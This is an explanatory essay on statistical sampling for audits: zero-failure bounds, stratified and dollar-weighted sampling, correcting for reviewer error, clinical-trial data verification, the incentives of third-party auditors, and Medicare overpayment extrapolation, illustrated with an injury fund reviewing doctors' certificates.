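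Suppose the reviewer reads 300 certificates and finds them all sound. The failure rate may not be zero, but a high rate would make this result unlikely. To find the highest rate that would still produce it 5% of the time, she solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the answer is close to 3/300, or 1%. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n checks without a failure is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples above 30, so that they would not mistake a short run of operations without complications for proof of safety.

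An example in the PCAOB's sampling standard follows the same arithmetic. If an accountant can tolerate a failure rate of 5% and finds no failures in 60 items, he may conclude that there is little risk that the true rate is higher. Two failures may be too many to support that conclusion, even though two in 60 is 3.3%, which is below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time.

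The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic, so it should not be used as an estimate of the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* cautions that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. Suppose the fund has ten regional offices of equal size and finds no failures in 300 checks at each. The bound for each office is 1%, so averaging the ten bounds gives 1% for the whole fund, whereas pooling all 3,000 clean checks gives 0.1%.

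Even a large sample with no failures does not rule out rare ones. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* describes tests on 1,248 stored animal samples from across Thailand. By the detection formula, a random sample of that size would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one infected animal if 0.5% of animals carried the virus, but only a 71% chance if 0.1% did. Stored samples also may not be a random selection of a country's animals, and the formula cannot correct for that.

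A plan that tolerates no failures can fail good attesters. If the fund demands 299 clean checks to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a group of doctors whose true rate is 0.5% will fail the test 78% of the time. The fund could instead read more certificates and allow a few failures. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes such plans, in which the analyst sets a maximum number of positive tests in advance. In a large population, the fund could allow one failure and keep the same confidence if it read 473 certificates instead of 299.

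### Stratified sampling

If the reviewer knows that some kinds of certificate fail more often than others, she can divide the list into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 certificates are for back pain, and 20% of those are unsupported. The other 8,000 are for injuries that show clearly on a scan, and 1.25% of those are unsupported, so the overall rate is 5%. A simple random sample of 400 would estimate that rate to within about 2.1 percentage points.

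The easiest way to divide the 400 is in proportion to the size of each group, which gives 80 back-pain certificates and 320 others. This barely narrows the margin, which is still about 2 points. If she reads 190 back-pain certificates and 210 others instead, the margin falls to about 1.7 points, which would take a simple random sample of about 670 certificates to match. The second division, called Neyman allocation, sets each group's share of the sample in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its results vary. The reviewer has to guess that variation from an earlier audit or a small trial. The HHS Office of Inspector General warns that if she guesses badly, the estimate may be worse than under proportional allocation.

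She also has to weight the results, because back-pain certificates make up nearly half of her sample but only a fifth of the list. If she finds 38 failures among the 190 back-pain certificates (20%) and 3 among the 210 others (1.4%), the correct estimate for the whole list is one fifth of 20% plus four fifths of 1.4%, or about 5%. The unweighted figure, 41 failures out of 400, would overstate the rate at just over 10%.

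Poorly chosen strata can make an estimate less precise. The HHS Office of Inspector General describes a team that drew 35 claims for each of three kinds of medical equipment, then discovered that one kind made up 90% of the list. If the other two kinds split the rest equally and all three failed at the same rate, those 105 claims would give an estimate only as precise as 43 claims drawn at random from the whole list. Using more than six strata also adds little precision.

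### Sampling by the dollar

An auditor who cares mainly about money can give larger claims a higher chance of selection. In monetary-unit sampling, she draws individual dollars and audits the claims they belong to. Suppose the fund has paid $50 million on its 10,000 claims and she wants about 250 selections. She adds up the claims in order, picks a random starting point within the first $200,000, and then takes every 200,000th dollar. A $5,000 claim has a 2.5% chance of selection, a $50,000 claim has a 25% chance, and she is certain to pick any claim of $200,000 or more. A claimant gains nothing by splitting one large false claim into ten small ones, because the ten contain the same total dollars.

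The method appears to come from an accountant named Stringer and the statistician Frederick Stephan. According to the National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, they wanted a procedure that could support a reasonable conclusion even when every item in the sample was correct. The method assumes that errors are overstatements and that no error is larger than the recorded amount. Under those assumptions, the rule of three also applies to money, so if 300 selections contain no errors, the upper bound on falsely claimed dollars is about 1%.

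The same assumption makes the method poor at finding amounts that are too low. If a $50,000 claim appears in the books as $500, it is only as likely to be selected as a $500 claim, and an item recorded at zero cannot be selected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU regional and social spending, excludes zero and negative amounts from the main population for this method and lets auditors sample them separately.

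Weights can be based on something other than dollars. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes audits in which a batch's chance of selection is proportional to the largest error it could contain. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) use predictions about which transactions are wrong to guide the selection, if the predictions are good enough. A fund more worried about injuries than losses could weight each certificate by the harm it might do if false.

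### What to check in full

The PCAOB's rule against sampling when a mistake would be too serious also applies to single items, such as one that could by itself contain more error than the accountant can tolerate in total. In EU spending audits that use monetary-unit sampling, auditors normally examine every item whose value is above the selection interval and sample the rest. They count the errors in the fully checked items as found and project only the sampled results.

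The same approach suits dangerous items, however little money they involve. Suppose 200 of the fund's certificates also declare that a worker is fit to go back to operating a crane, and a false one could kill somebody. A random sample of 294 would include about six of these. If only one of the 200 were false, the reviewer would have to read 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it, so she may as well read them all and sample the other 9,800. This works only if she can tell from the list which certificates are dangerous. Otherwise, she has no smaller group to check in full.

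### When false attestations cluster

Visiting a few doctors and reading everything they signed is often cheaper than collecting single files from everywhere, but it can easily miss fraud confined to a few attesters, as it did with the ten dishonest doctors among 200. When only one attester is dishonest, the two methods differ even more in how likely they are to miss the fraud.

Suppose 50 doctors have each signed 200 of the 10,000 certificates, and one doctor's certificates are all false. If the reviewer draws 150 certificates at random from the whole list, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, since 2% of the list is false. If she picks three doctors at random and reads all 600 of their certificates, she has only a 6% chance of finding the fraud, since one of the three must be the dishonest doctor. To reach 95% this way, she would have to audit 48 of the 50 doctors,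 or 9,600 certificates.

Clustering also makes estimates less precise. Suppose r measures how alike two certificates from the same doctor are, from 0 (no more alike than any other two) to 1 (always the same result). Reading m certificates from each chosen doctor then multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 1 + (m − 1) × r. Even if r is only 0.05, the 600 certificates from three doctors would give an estimate about as precise as 55 certificates drawn individually.

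Fuller and colleagues report that for a Connecticut election with a 1% margin, auditing whole batches requires people to read more than 500,000 ballots, while drawing single ballots requires about 1,200. Officials may still choose whole batches because polling-place machines keep ballots in random order to protect voters' privacy, so finding a particular ballot can mean searching half a batch.

The reviewer can do better than either method by treating each doctor as a stratum and reading three certificates from each of the 50. This also comes to 150 certificates, but it is certain to catch a doctor whose certificates are all false. One certificate from each doctor would be enough for that. If the dishonest doctor lies on only half of his certificates, three from each doctor give an 88% chance of catching him, compared with 78% for 150 drawn from the whole list.

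A random sample of individual items is still valid when some of the items are related. Some statisticians have argued in disputes over Medicare-style overpayments that auditors must adjust their estimates when several sampled claims concern the same patient. The HHS Office of Inspector General replies that estimates made with its methods need no adjustment if the claims were selected without regard to the patient's identity. If 1,000 of 1,500 claims are wrong, a random sample of the claims gives an equally good estimate whether they belong to two patients or to 1,500.

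### How a sample goes wrong

A certificate that appears twice on the list used to draw the sample has twice the chance of selection, and deleting the copies after the draw does not restore equal chances. Sorting the list before the draw exposes most duplicates. Comparing the list's total with an independent count, such as the number of payments at the bank, can reveal omissions.

If the auditor cannot complete an incomplete list, she can allow for the missing entries. Bañuelos and Stark (2012), in *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies*, prove that an election audit keeps its guarantee if auditors count each ballot they draw but cannot find as the worst possible ballot for the reported winner. Suppose the fund's list has 9,800 certificates but up to 10,000 may exist. The reviewer draws numbers from 1 to 10,000 and counts any number above 9,800 as a failure. This can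 overstate the failure rate, but it prevents any missing certificates from causing her to understate it. She needs a firm upper limit on the true total, and separate evidence that nobody has altered or swapped the files. If the list has more certificates than are known to exist, she should suspect invented entries.

**Missing files.** When a reviewer asks for 400 files and the clinics cannot produce 20 of them, the reviewer needs a rule for handling the missing ones. The European Commission allows auditors, in exceptional cases, to replace or exclude items whose documents are unavailable. When accountants test whether a company follows its own procedures, the PCAOB tells them ordinarily to count such items as failures and to consider why the documents are missing. The PCAOB's stricter rule is safer for an audit of attestations, because a dishonest doctor can choose which files to lose. If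 10 of the 380 available files are unsupported, the failure rate in the sample is between 2.5% (10 of 400) and 7.5% (30 of 400), and replacing the missing files would hide that uncertainty.

But files also disappear for innocent reasons. The HHS Office of Inspector General considers a flood that destroys the documents for half of a nurse's claims, and finds no easy way to handle those claims. Treating them as correct may understate the fraud, while assuming that they resemble the claims with surviving documents raises legal and technical questions. A flood affects every file in the room, so gaps are more suspicious when they occur mainly in the requested files or mainly with one doctor.

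**Substitution and removal.** Replacing or removing selected items distorts the result. A reviewer who cannot find certificate 4,117 may take 4,118 instead, or a clinic may send a better file than the one she requested. Anyone can check for substitutions by repeating the draw from the saved seed and comparing the selected numbers with the files she read. As an example of removal, the HHS Office of Inspector General describes a team that found five cancelled claims in a sample of 40 and calculated its estimate from the other 35. The five were a sign that the whole list contained cancelled claims, so the team should have kept them and allowed for them in the calculation.

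**Excluding failures.** An auditor may decide that a failure was a one-off and leave it out of the count. Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) allows this only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has made the auditor highly certain that the failure doesn't affect the rest of the population. A failure left out without a record of that work should be counted.

Advance notice of which files the reviewer will read gives doctors time to repair them, and the sample then shows how well they prepare for an audit. In electronic records, notes created or edited between the request and the visit are signs of this. The reviewer can also request a second random set for immediate delivery and compare the failure rates. Random selection within each item also helps. In the Java road study, engineers chose where to dig at random, so officials could not improve only those spots.

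A reviewer who keeps sampling until she likes the result makes a clean finding less reliable. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%, and the fund will accept a group of certificates if a random sample of 60 is clean. A single sample has about a 5% chance of being clean. If the reviewer draws a fresh 60 after each failure and reports only the sample that passes, five attempts give her a 21% chance of a clean result. The signs are a sample size that differs from the written plan, or unreported earlier draws.

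Changing the sample size can cause problems even when nobody intends to cheat. In another example from the HHS Office of Inspector General, a team plans to read 100 claims, finds that 9 of the first 10 are improper, and decides that 30 will be enough. Standard formulas assume a fixed sample size, so the estimate may be invalid. An auditor who wants to check the results along the way needs a sequential method, such as the one Shekhar and colleagues developed for financial audits.

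## Mistakes and bias in the audit itself

The usual formulas for sample size assume that the injury fund's reviewer fails every false certificate and passes every true one. No reviewer is that accurate, and reading more files doesn't make her judgment of each one more accurate. A fund that checks every claim will still pay some false ones, and it may reject a surprising number of honest ones.

### What a full review gets wrong

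A reviewer's sensitivity is the share of false certificates that she fails, and her specificity is the share of true certificates that she passes. Suppose 1% of the fund's 10,000 certificates are false, and a reviewer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads them all. She catches 90 of the 100 false certificates and misses 10. She also wrongly fails 5% of the 9,900 true ones, which is 495. So only 90 of the 585 certificates she fails are false.

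Most of her flags are wrong because true certificates outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on the true ones produces many mistakes. Her flags would be much more reliable if false certificates were common:

| True failure rate | Certificates flagged | False certificates among them | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| 5% | 925 | 450 | 49% |
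| 20% | 2,200 | 1,800 | 82% |

The fund can cheaply reduce wrongful rejections by having a second reviewer read only the 585 flagged files. If he is as accurate as the first reviewer, and his mistakes are independent of hers, both will fail 81 false certificates and about 25 true ones. The fund then wrongly rejects about 25 honest workers instead of 495, but pays 19 false certificates instead of 10. If both reviewers instead read everything and the fund rejected any file that either failed, it would catch 99 false certificates and reject about 965 true ones. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (2024) analyses the same two rules for medical tests, and notes that requiring both tests to be positive usually makes a disease look rarer than it is. Reviewers' mistakes are seldom fully independent, since an illegible scan will confuse both of them, so a second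 reading usually helps less than these figures suggest.

### Correcting the failure rate

If the fund took the 585 flags at face value, it would report a failure rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true one. It can correct the figure if it knows the reviewer's error rates. Let p be the true failure rate, s her sensitivity, c her specificity and q the share of certificates she flags. Her flags consist of the false certificates she catches and the true ones she wrongly fails, so

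q = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening. With the fund's figures, p is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085/0.85, which is 1%. The correction recovers the rate but does not show which 90 of the 585 certificates are false.

Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes also amplifies sampling error. If she reads a random 400 certificates, the margin of error on the corrected rate is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a perfect reviewer. She would have to read about 3,100 certificates to match the perfect reviewer's margin.

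Even those margins are correct only if the fund knows the reviewer's error rates exactly. When false certificates are rare, the fund most needs to know how often she fails true ones. If her specificity were 96% instead of 95%, the same 585 flags would imply a failure rate of 2.2%. If it were 94%, they would imply a rate below zero, which is impossible, so the fund would know that one of its figures was wrong. A mistake about sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 1% to 1.1%.

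In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) correct an HIV survey in East Africa for errors in the rapid test it used. In the survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. In an earlier study, the test had correctly cleared 31 of 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the earlier study measured specificity on only 32 people.

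The correction fails when s + c = 1, because the reviewer is then as likely to fail a true certificate as a false one and her flags carry no information. Near that point, the estimate is very unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning about AI models that researchers use as judges. A weak auditor can also make a bad population look clean. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in the work of AI agents handling transactions. As a rough illustration, the paper suggests that if such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%. It concludes that a reported rate near zero is no evidence that the true rate is low.

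### Deferring to the doctor or judging afresh

A reviewer's error rates depend partly on the standard the fund tells her to apply. In deferential review, she fails a certificate only if no reasonable doctor could have signed it on the evidence. In fresh review (de novo review, in legal terms), she reaches her own conclusion from the scans and notes and fails any certificate she disagrees with.

The choice between deferring to the original judgement and judging afresh matters most where competent people often disagree. Auditors of the diet-drug claims, for example, disagreed over heart scans. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared two sets of records that each classified the same 460 scans by how a patient's tumour had responded to treatment. The records disagreed on 62 scans, 58 of them by only one category.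 A deferential reviewer would pass most one-category differences, whereas one judging afresh would count each as a failure.

Deference therefore reduces false rejections and increases false acceptances. Suppose it lowers the fund reviewer's sensitivity from 90% to 60% but raises her specificity from 95% to 99.5%. For 10,000 certificates, the mistakes would be:

| | Fresh review | Deferential review |
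|---|---|---|
| **1% of certificates false** | | |
| False certificates accepted | 10 | 40 |
| True certificates rejected | 495 | about 50 |
| **20% of certificates false** | | |
| False certificates accepted | 200 | 800 |
| True certificates rejected | 400 | 40 |

At a failure rate of 1%, deferring to the doctors costs the fund $150,000 more in false claims, at $5,000 each, and spares about 445 honest claimants from wrongful rejection. Deferring is better if a wrongful rejection does more than about $340 of harm, which seems likely for an injured man who cannot work. At a failure rate of 20%, the harm would have to exceed $8,000. A fund should therefore defer more to its doctors when it has good reason to trust them.

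The standard of review also changes the failure rate the fund reports. At a true rate of 1%, the reviewer flags 5.85% of certificates under fresh review and 1.1% under deferential review. If the fund switched from fresh to deferential review between two audits, its doctors would seem to have improved greatly even if they had changed nothing. The written definition of a failure should therefore include the standard of review.

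A reviewer has reason to defer to the medical judgement of a doctor who examined the worker, including his reading of a scan, because he may know things that the file omits. She should still check the facts herself, such as whether he saw the worker and whether the scan is the worker's, because a dishonest doctor can easily write a certificate that a reasonable doctor might have signed.

### Full checking in clinical trials

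Medical researchers have compared full and reduced checking directly. In a clinical trial, hospital staff copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's forms. Monitors working for the sponsor then visit the hospital and compare the forms with the records, which is called source data verification. Many sponsors used to check every entry. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that this checking accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

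Tudur Smith and colleagues studied a British trial with 533 cancer patients at 75 centres. Towards the end of the trial, monitors checked all the important data for every patient and entered the results in a separate database, so the researchers could analyse the trial with and without the full check. The check found 29 deaths that were missing from the original data, but the estimated effect of the new treatment on survival was the same in both analyses (a hazard ratio of 1.18, slightly in the treatment's favour). Most errors looked like random copying mistakes and were about equally common in both treatment groups, so they did not favour either treatment.

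The result for tumour response changed much more. The odds of a response were 2.45 times as high with the new treatment as with the standard one in the original data, and 1.67 times as high after the full check. Most of the change came from scans that were in only one of the two databases. The monitors had found 125 classified scans that the original data lacked, but had missed 35 that it contained. They also did not notice that four patients had never been eligible for the trial, which the original data recorded correctly. The researchers could not be certain that the fully checked version was more accurate.

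To check survival data, the researchers obtained dates of death from the national register for about £2,000. This worked better than checking the same information at the hospitals, which they estimated cost at least £21,000. The study covers a single trial whose centres had no obvious incentive to cheat, so it is weak evidence about fraud.

Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, examined 1,168 trials from 53 sponsors. Staff corrected 3.7% of entries for any reason after initial entry, and in the median trial, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1% of entries. They concluded that such checking has a negligible effect on data quality. The researchers worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and for Medidata, which sells trial software.

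The number of corrections poorly measures the value of checking, because it omits the errors that monitors missed and gives equal weight to a mistyped date and an unreported heart attack. In the median trial, 11.8% of all adverse events (harms to patients during the trial) and 3.6% of serious ones entered the database within a week of a monitor's check. Some of these events would have come to light anyway, but a monitor who looks only at the forms cannot find a harm that nobody recorded on them.

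Randomised comparisons are stronger evidence. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) reports a German study that randomly assigned trial sites either to frequent visits with full verification or to monitoring focused on the main risks. "Not inferior" means that any disadvantage of the risk-adapted monitoring was smaller than a limit the researchers had set beforehand. According to Hamidi and colleagues, a 2021 Cochrane review of eight prospective studies reached a similar conclusion about serious findings, with moderate certainty.

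Hamidi and colleagues suggest that these results may arise because full verification itself misses many errors, so cutting it back makes little difference. They reviewed 28 articles and found none that measured the sensitivity and specificity of source data verification against the truth. They therefore warn sponsors against reducing verification without knowing what it would have caught.

Guidance has moved away from checking everything. *Monitoring in practice*, a survey of British academic trials, quotes the 2016 revision of the international good-clinical-practice guideline, which told sponsors to take a "systematic, prioritized, risk-based approach" and let them monitor on site, centrally or both. A 2025 revision replaced that text but kept the emphasis on risk. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, also presents alternatives to reviewing all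 the data. It considers the evidence relatively strong for central statistical monitoring, in which analysts look for odd patterns across sites. Such methods can also expose fraud. Tudur Smith and colleagues describe a European stroke trial in which central checks first detected one site's invented data on 438 patients, which visiting monitors had missed.

### A small careful audit or a full quick one

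None of these studies tested exactly whether a small, careful audit is better than a full but thin one, though their results seem to suggest it is. Which is better depends on what the audit is for.

Suppose 5% of the fund's certificates are false, and it can afford either a quick look at all 10,000 or a careful reading of 2,500. The quick look has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%, so it catches 200 of the 500 false certificates and wrongly fails 475 true ones. The careful reading has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, so it catches about 112 false certificates and wrongly fails about 24 true ones.

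The careful sample gives a better estimate of the failure rate, because its result needs little correction, and it treats doctors and claimants more fairly. But the quick look catches more false certificates, an expected 40% of them compared with 22.5% for the careful sample. These figures are the share of certificates read multiplied by the sensitivity. Deterrence depends on the expected share of lies that auditors can prove, and they can prove few with a quick look.

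The trial evidence mostly concerns estimation. A trial compares two groups of patients, and random copying errors that affect both groups equally rarely change which treatment looks better. But an injury fund has to decide each worker's claim, and errors in different files don't cancel out. The evidence therefore supports reduced checking to estimate a failure rate, but not to correct individual claims.

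The fund can also combine the two approaches. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a method called PPI++, which uses a quick check of every certificate to adjust the estimate from a carefully read sample. Suppose a careful reading of 400 random certificates finds that 5% are false. The quick check flags 8% of those 400 but only 6.75% of the whole list, so false certificates are probably slightly overrepresented in the sample. The fund lowers its estimate by a fraction of the difference, choosing the fraction that makes the estimate least variable. In this example the fraction is about a quarter, so the estimate falls to 4.7%. Because the quick check is weak, the gain in precision is small.

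### Auditors who work for the firms they check

Carelessness produces errors in both directions, but an attester or auditor who depends on the firm being checked tends to err in its favour. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting plants there had to file a yearly report from a private audit firm, which they chose and paid. The firm measured the plant's emissions on three visits. In the injury fund's terms, the plant was the claimant and the audit firm was the attester. A report cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly, so some firms had probably not taken them.

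The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half of them by lottery to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's audit firm at random.
- A central fund paid the firm a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the firm's readings on unannounced visits, called backchecks, typically within a couple of weeks.
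- In the second year, firms whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked some plants under the old system, without warning the audit firms that this might happen. The firms had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% that were at 75% to 100% of the limit. The backchecks found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, the firms had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

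Under the new system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common, at roughly 5% of readings. Firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better firms. Plants knew when the audit firm would visit and could run cleaner that day, which may explain some of the original gap without dishonest reporting. But plants under the new system also knew, and their gap was far smaller.

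About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the strongest reason to cut. The size of the effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

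The experiment cannot show how much the backchecks contributed, because every plant in the new system received them together with random assignment and central payment, and no group had only backchecks or everything except backchecks. Testing all sixteen combinations of the four parts would have left about 30 plants in each, which is too few, and some combinations are impossible because paying for accuracy requires measuring it. Each part also probably depends on the others. A reputation for leniency would stay profitable despite the backchecks if plants could still choose their audit firm. Without anyone checking the readings, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned firm.

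There are some hints about the separate effects. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the incentive itself mattered, though something else could have changed at the same time. At plants under the old system, audit firms also reported more accurately after a recent backcheck. Duflo and colleagues call that evidence tentative. A fund that copied only the 20% backchecks could not count on an 80% fall in false reports.

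### Measuring an auditor's errors

The fund can check its reviewer with a re-audit, much as the engineers checked the audit firms. A second reviewer reads some of the same files without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. He needs a random sample of both the files she passed and the files she flagged, because any false certificates she missed are in the files she passed.

Finding the false certificates that the first reviewer passed takes a lot of reading when they are rare. In the full review that flagged 585 certificates, she passed 9,415, of which only 10 were false. A second reviewer who made no mistakes would need to read about 2,440 of the passed certificates for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

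Comparing two reviewers' decisions can also reveal what each missed. Suppose both read all 10,000 certificates, and further investigation confirms which of the flagged ones are false. If he found 90 false certificates and she had flagged 81 of those, her sensitivity is about 81/90, or 90%. This works only if their mistakes are independent. If 20 of the 100 false certificates are forgeries that neither reviewer could recognise, and each catches 90% of the rest, the calculation still gives 90% although the true figure is 72%. Where possible, the fund should check her decisions against an outside record that isn't subject to either reviewer's weaknesses, as the cancer trial did with the death register.

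Planted files let a fund test its reviewers even when real false certificates are scarce. The fund prepares files with known answers, mixes them in with the real ones, counts how many the reviewer judges correctly, and removes them before anyone pays a claim. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 theoretical paper by Rahman that recommends a similar arrangement, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it, but they used backchecks instead because pollution already varies on its own.

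If the reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted false files, the fund knows her sensitivity to within about 6 points. Specificity needs a larger test, because a one-point error in it can double the estimated failure rate. To measure a specificity of 95% to within one point, the fund needs about 1,800 files known to be sound, which can be real certificates that earlier careful reviews have cleared.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used known answers to measure an AI model's errors. The model judged whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, which assumes that it was equally accurate on all of them.

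That assumption is often too generous for planted certificates. The fund's staff can only plant the kinds of fraud they have thought of, and a clumsy forgery is easier to spot than a professional one. A reviewer who suspects that a file is a test may also read it more carefully. Staff can make the test harder by basing some planted files on frauds that once got past a reviewer. If the reviewer cannot tell which files are tests, she has a reason to read them all carefully.

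## Deciding unexamined claims from a sample

Once the reviewer has read her sample and allowed for her own mistakes, someone has to decide what to do about the unread claims. American health programmes routinely demand money back on such claims, and a few courts have awarded damages to injured people without trying their cases.

### From 100 claims to a demand for $690,000

Suppose Medicare has paid a clinic on 20,000 claims, and a contractor (a private firm that reviews claims for Medicare) draws 100 of them at random. For each one, the contractor subtracts what Medicare should have paid from what it did pay. The overpayments average $50, counting the many claims with none, and their standard deviation is $120. The contractor then works out the demand in four steps:

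1. Multiply the average overpayment by the number of claims. This gives $50 × 20,000, or $1,000,000, which statisticians call the point estimate.
2. Divide the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. This gives $120/10, or $12, which is roughly how far the average of such a sample tends to fall from the true average.
3. Multiply that by the number of claims, to get a standard error of $240,000 for the total.
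4. Subtract about 1.29 standard errors, or $310,000, from the point estimate. The result, about $690,000, is the one-sided 90% lower bound.

If the formula's assumptions hold, the bound will be below the true overpayment in about nine audits out of ten.

CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), which revises the contractors' manual, instructs contractors to demand the lower bound in most situations. The clinic will very likely repay less than it owes, but the contractor can use a sample too small to support a demand for the full $1,000,000. Contractors may still demand the point estimate if it is precise enough and they have sound statistical reasons.

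The lower bound also gives the payer a reason to sample more. With 400 claims instead of 100, and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would rise to about $846,000. If each review costs $200, the contractor would spend another $60,000 to recover about $155,000 more.

Each dollar of overpayment in the sample adds $200 to the point estimate, so the rules for judging individual claims matter a great deal. CMS counts a claim as an overpayment if the clinic cannot produce the records, so one lost file for a $300 claim adds $60,000 to the estimate. Underpayments count as negative overpayments. If the clinic was legally without fault on a claim, the contractor records its overpayment as zero. The demand cannot exceed the total Medicare paid on all the claims.

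The calculation has to suit the way the contractor drew the sample. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *What Providers Need to Know About Statistical Sampling & Extrapolation* gives an example in which reviewers checked 64 of a provider's 1,757 claims. They found $181,979 in overpayments out of $286,569 paid, or 64%. The sampled claims averaged about $4,480 each, compared with about $920 for all 1,757, so the sample probably favoured large claims. Multiplying the average overpayment by 1,757 would give about $5 million, but the state had paid only $1,620,423 in total. Applying the 64% rate to that total gives a more plausible $1.03 million. The department's own estimate, after statistical adjustments, was $838,370.

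### Skewed overpayments

The lower bound assumes that the averages of repeated samples follow a bell curve. They do so closely if the sample is large enough, but overpayments are often very uneven, with no error in many claims and huge errors in a few. ICD10monitor's *Statistical Extrapolation in Medicare Audits*, by a statistician who testifies in these disputes, warns that even 100 claims may be too few when the data are this skewed. CMS concedes that contractors cannot always guarantee the nominal 90% confidence level, but considers the standard methods generally appropriate.

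Which side loses depends on the direction of the skew. Suppose 2% of the clinic's claims are overpaid by $2,500 each and the rest are correct, so the true total is still $1,000,000. About 40% of samples of 100 will contain at most one bad claim, and the lower bound will then be zero or less, so the contractor can demand nothing. A sample with two bad claims, the average number, gives a bound of only about $92,000. The bound exceeds the true total in only about 5% of audits, so the clinic rarely faces an excessive demand, but Medicare usually recovers very little.

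Suppose that Medicare overpaid 99% of the claims by $60 and underpaid the other 1% by $940. The true total is again $1,000,000, but 37% of samples will miss every underpaid claim. In those samples, all 100 claims show the same $60 overpayment, the standard error is zero, and the "lower bound" is $1.2 million. More than a third of audits would therefore demand $200,000 too much from the clinic, although the method should produce an excessive demand in only a tenth. Such large underpayments are probably rare, but a milder version of the problem can arise when nearly every claim is wrong and a sample can easily miss the few correct ones.

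The Health Care Financing Administration (now CMS) suggested a partial remedy in *Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2001). The contractor can review every very large payment and sample the rest, as in EU spending audits, so that the largest payments add nothing to the sampling error. This helps only if large overpayments occur mainly on large payments, because the contractor knows the size of each payment before the review but not how much of it was overpaid.

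### When Medicare may extrapolate

Congress restricted extrapolation in 2003. Under *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that covers Medicare, a contractor may extrapolate only if the health secretary determines that there is "a sustained or high level of payment error" or that documented training has failed to correct the problem. Otherwise, Medicare can recover only the overpayments it has identified claim by claim.

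The threshold for a high error level is looser than it sounds. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) gave an error rate of at least 50% in an earlier review as an example. The 2023 revision replaced that figure with a comparison to similar providers. Contractors can also rely on a provider's history, information from law enforcement, or allegations by a current or former employee. Congress barred providers from challenging the finding of a high error level in court or through Medicare's appeals process.

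JD Supra's *Third Circuit Holds Judicial Review of Extrapolated Overpayment Determinations is Precluded* describes a case that the court decided by applying the bar on review. A contractor used one sample both to find that a provider, Balko, had a high error rate and to calculate an overpayment of $857,109. Balko objected to this double use, and the objection has some statistical merit. A provider close to the threshold gets a demand only if its sample happens to have a high error rate, so the estimates behind such demands will be too high on average. Using the lower bound offsets some of this bias, and a fresh sample for the estimate would remove it.

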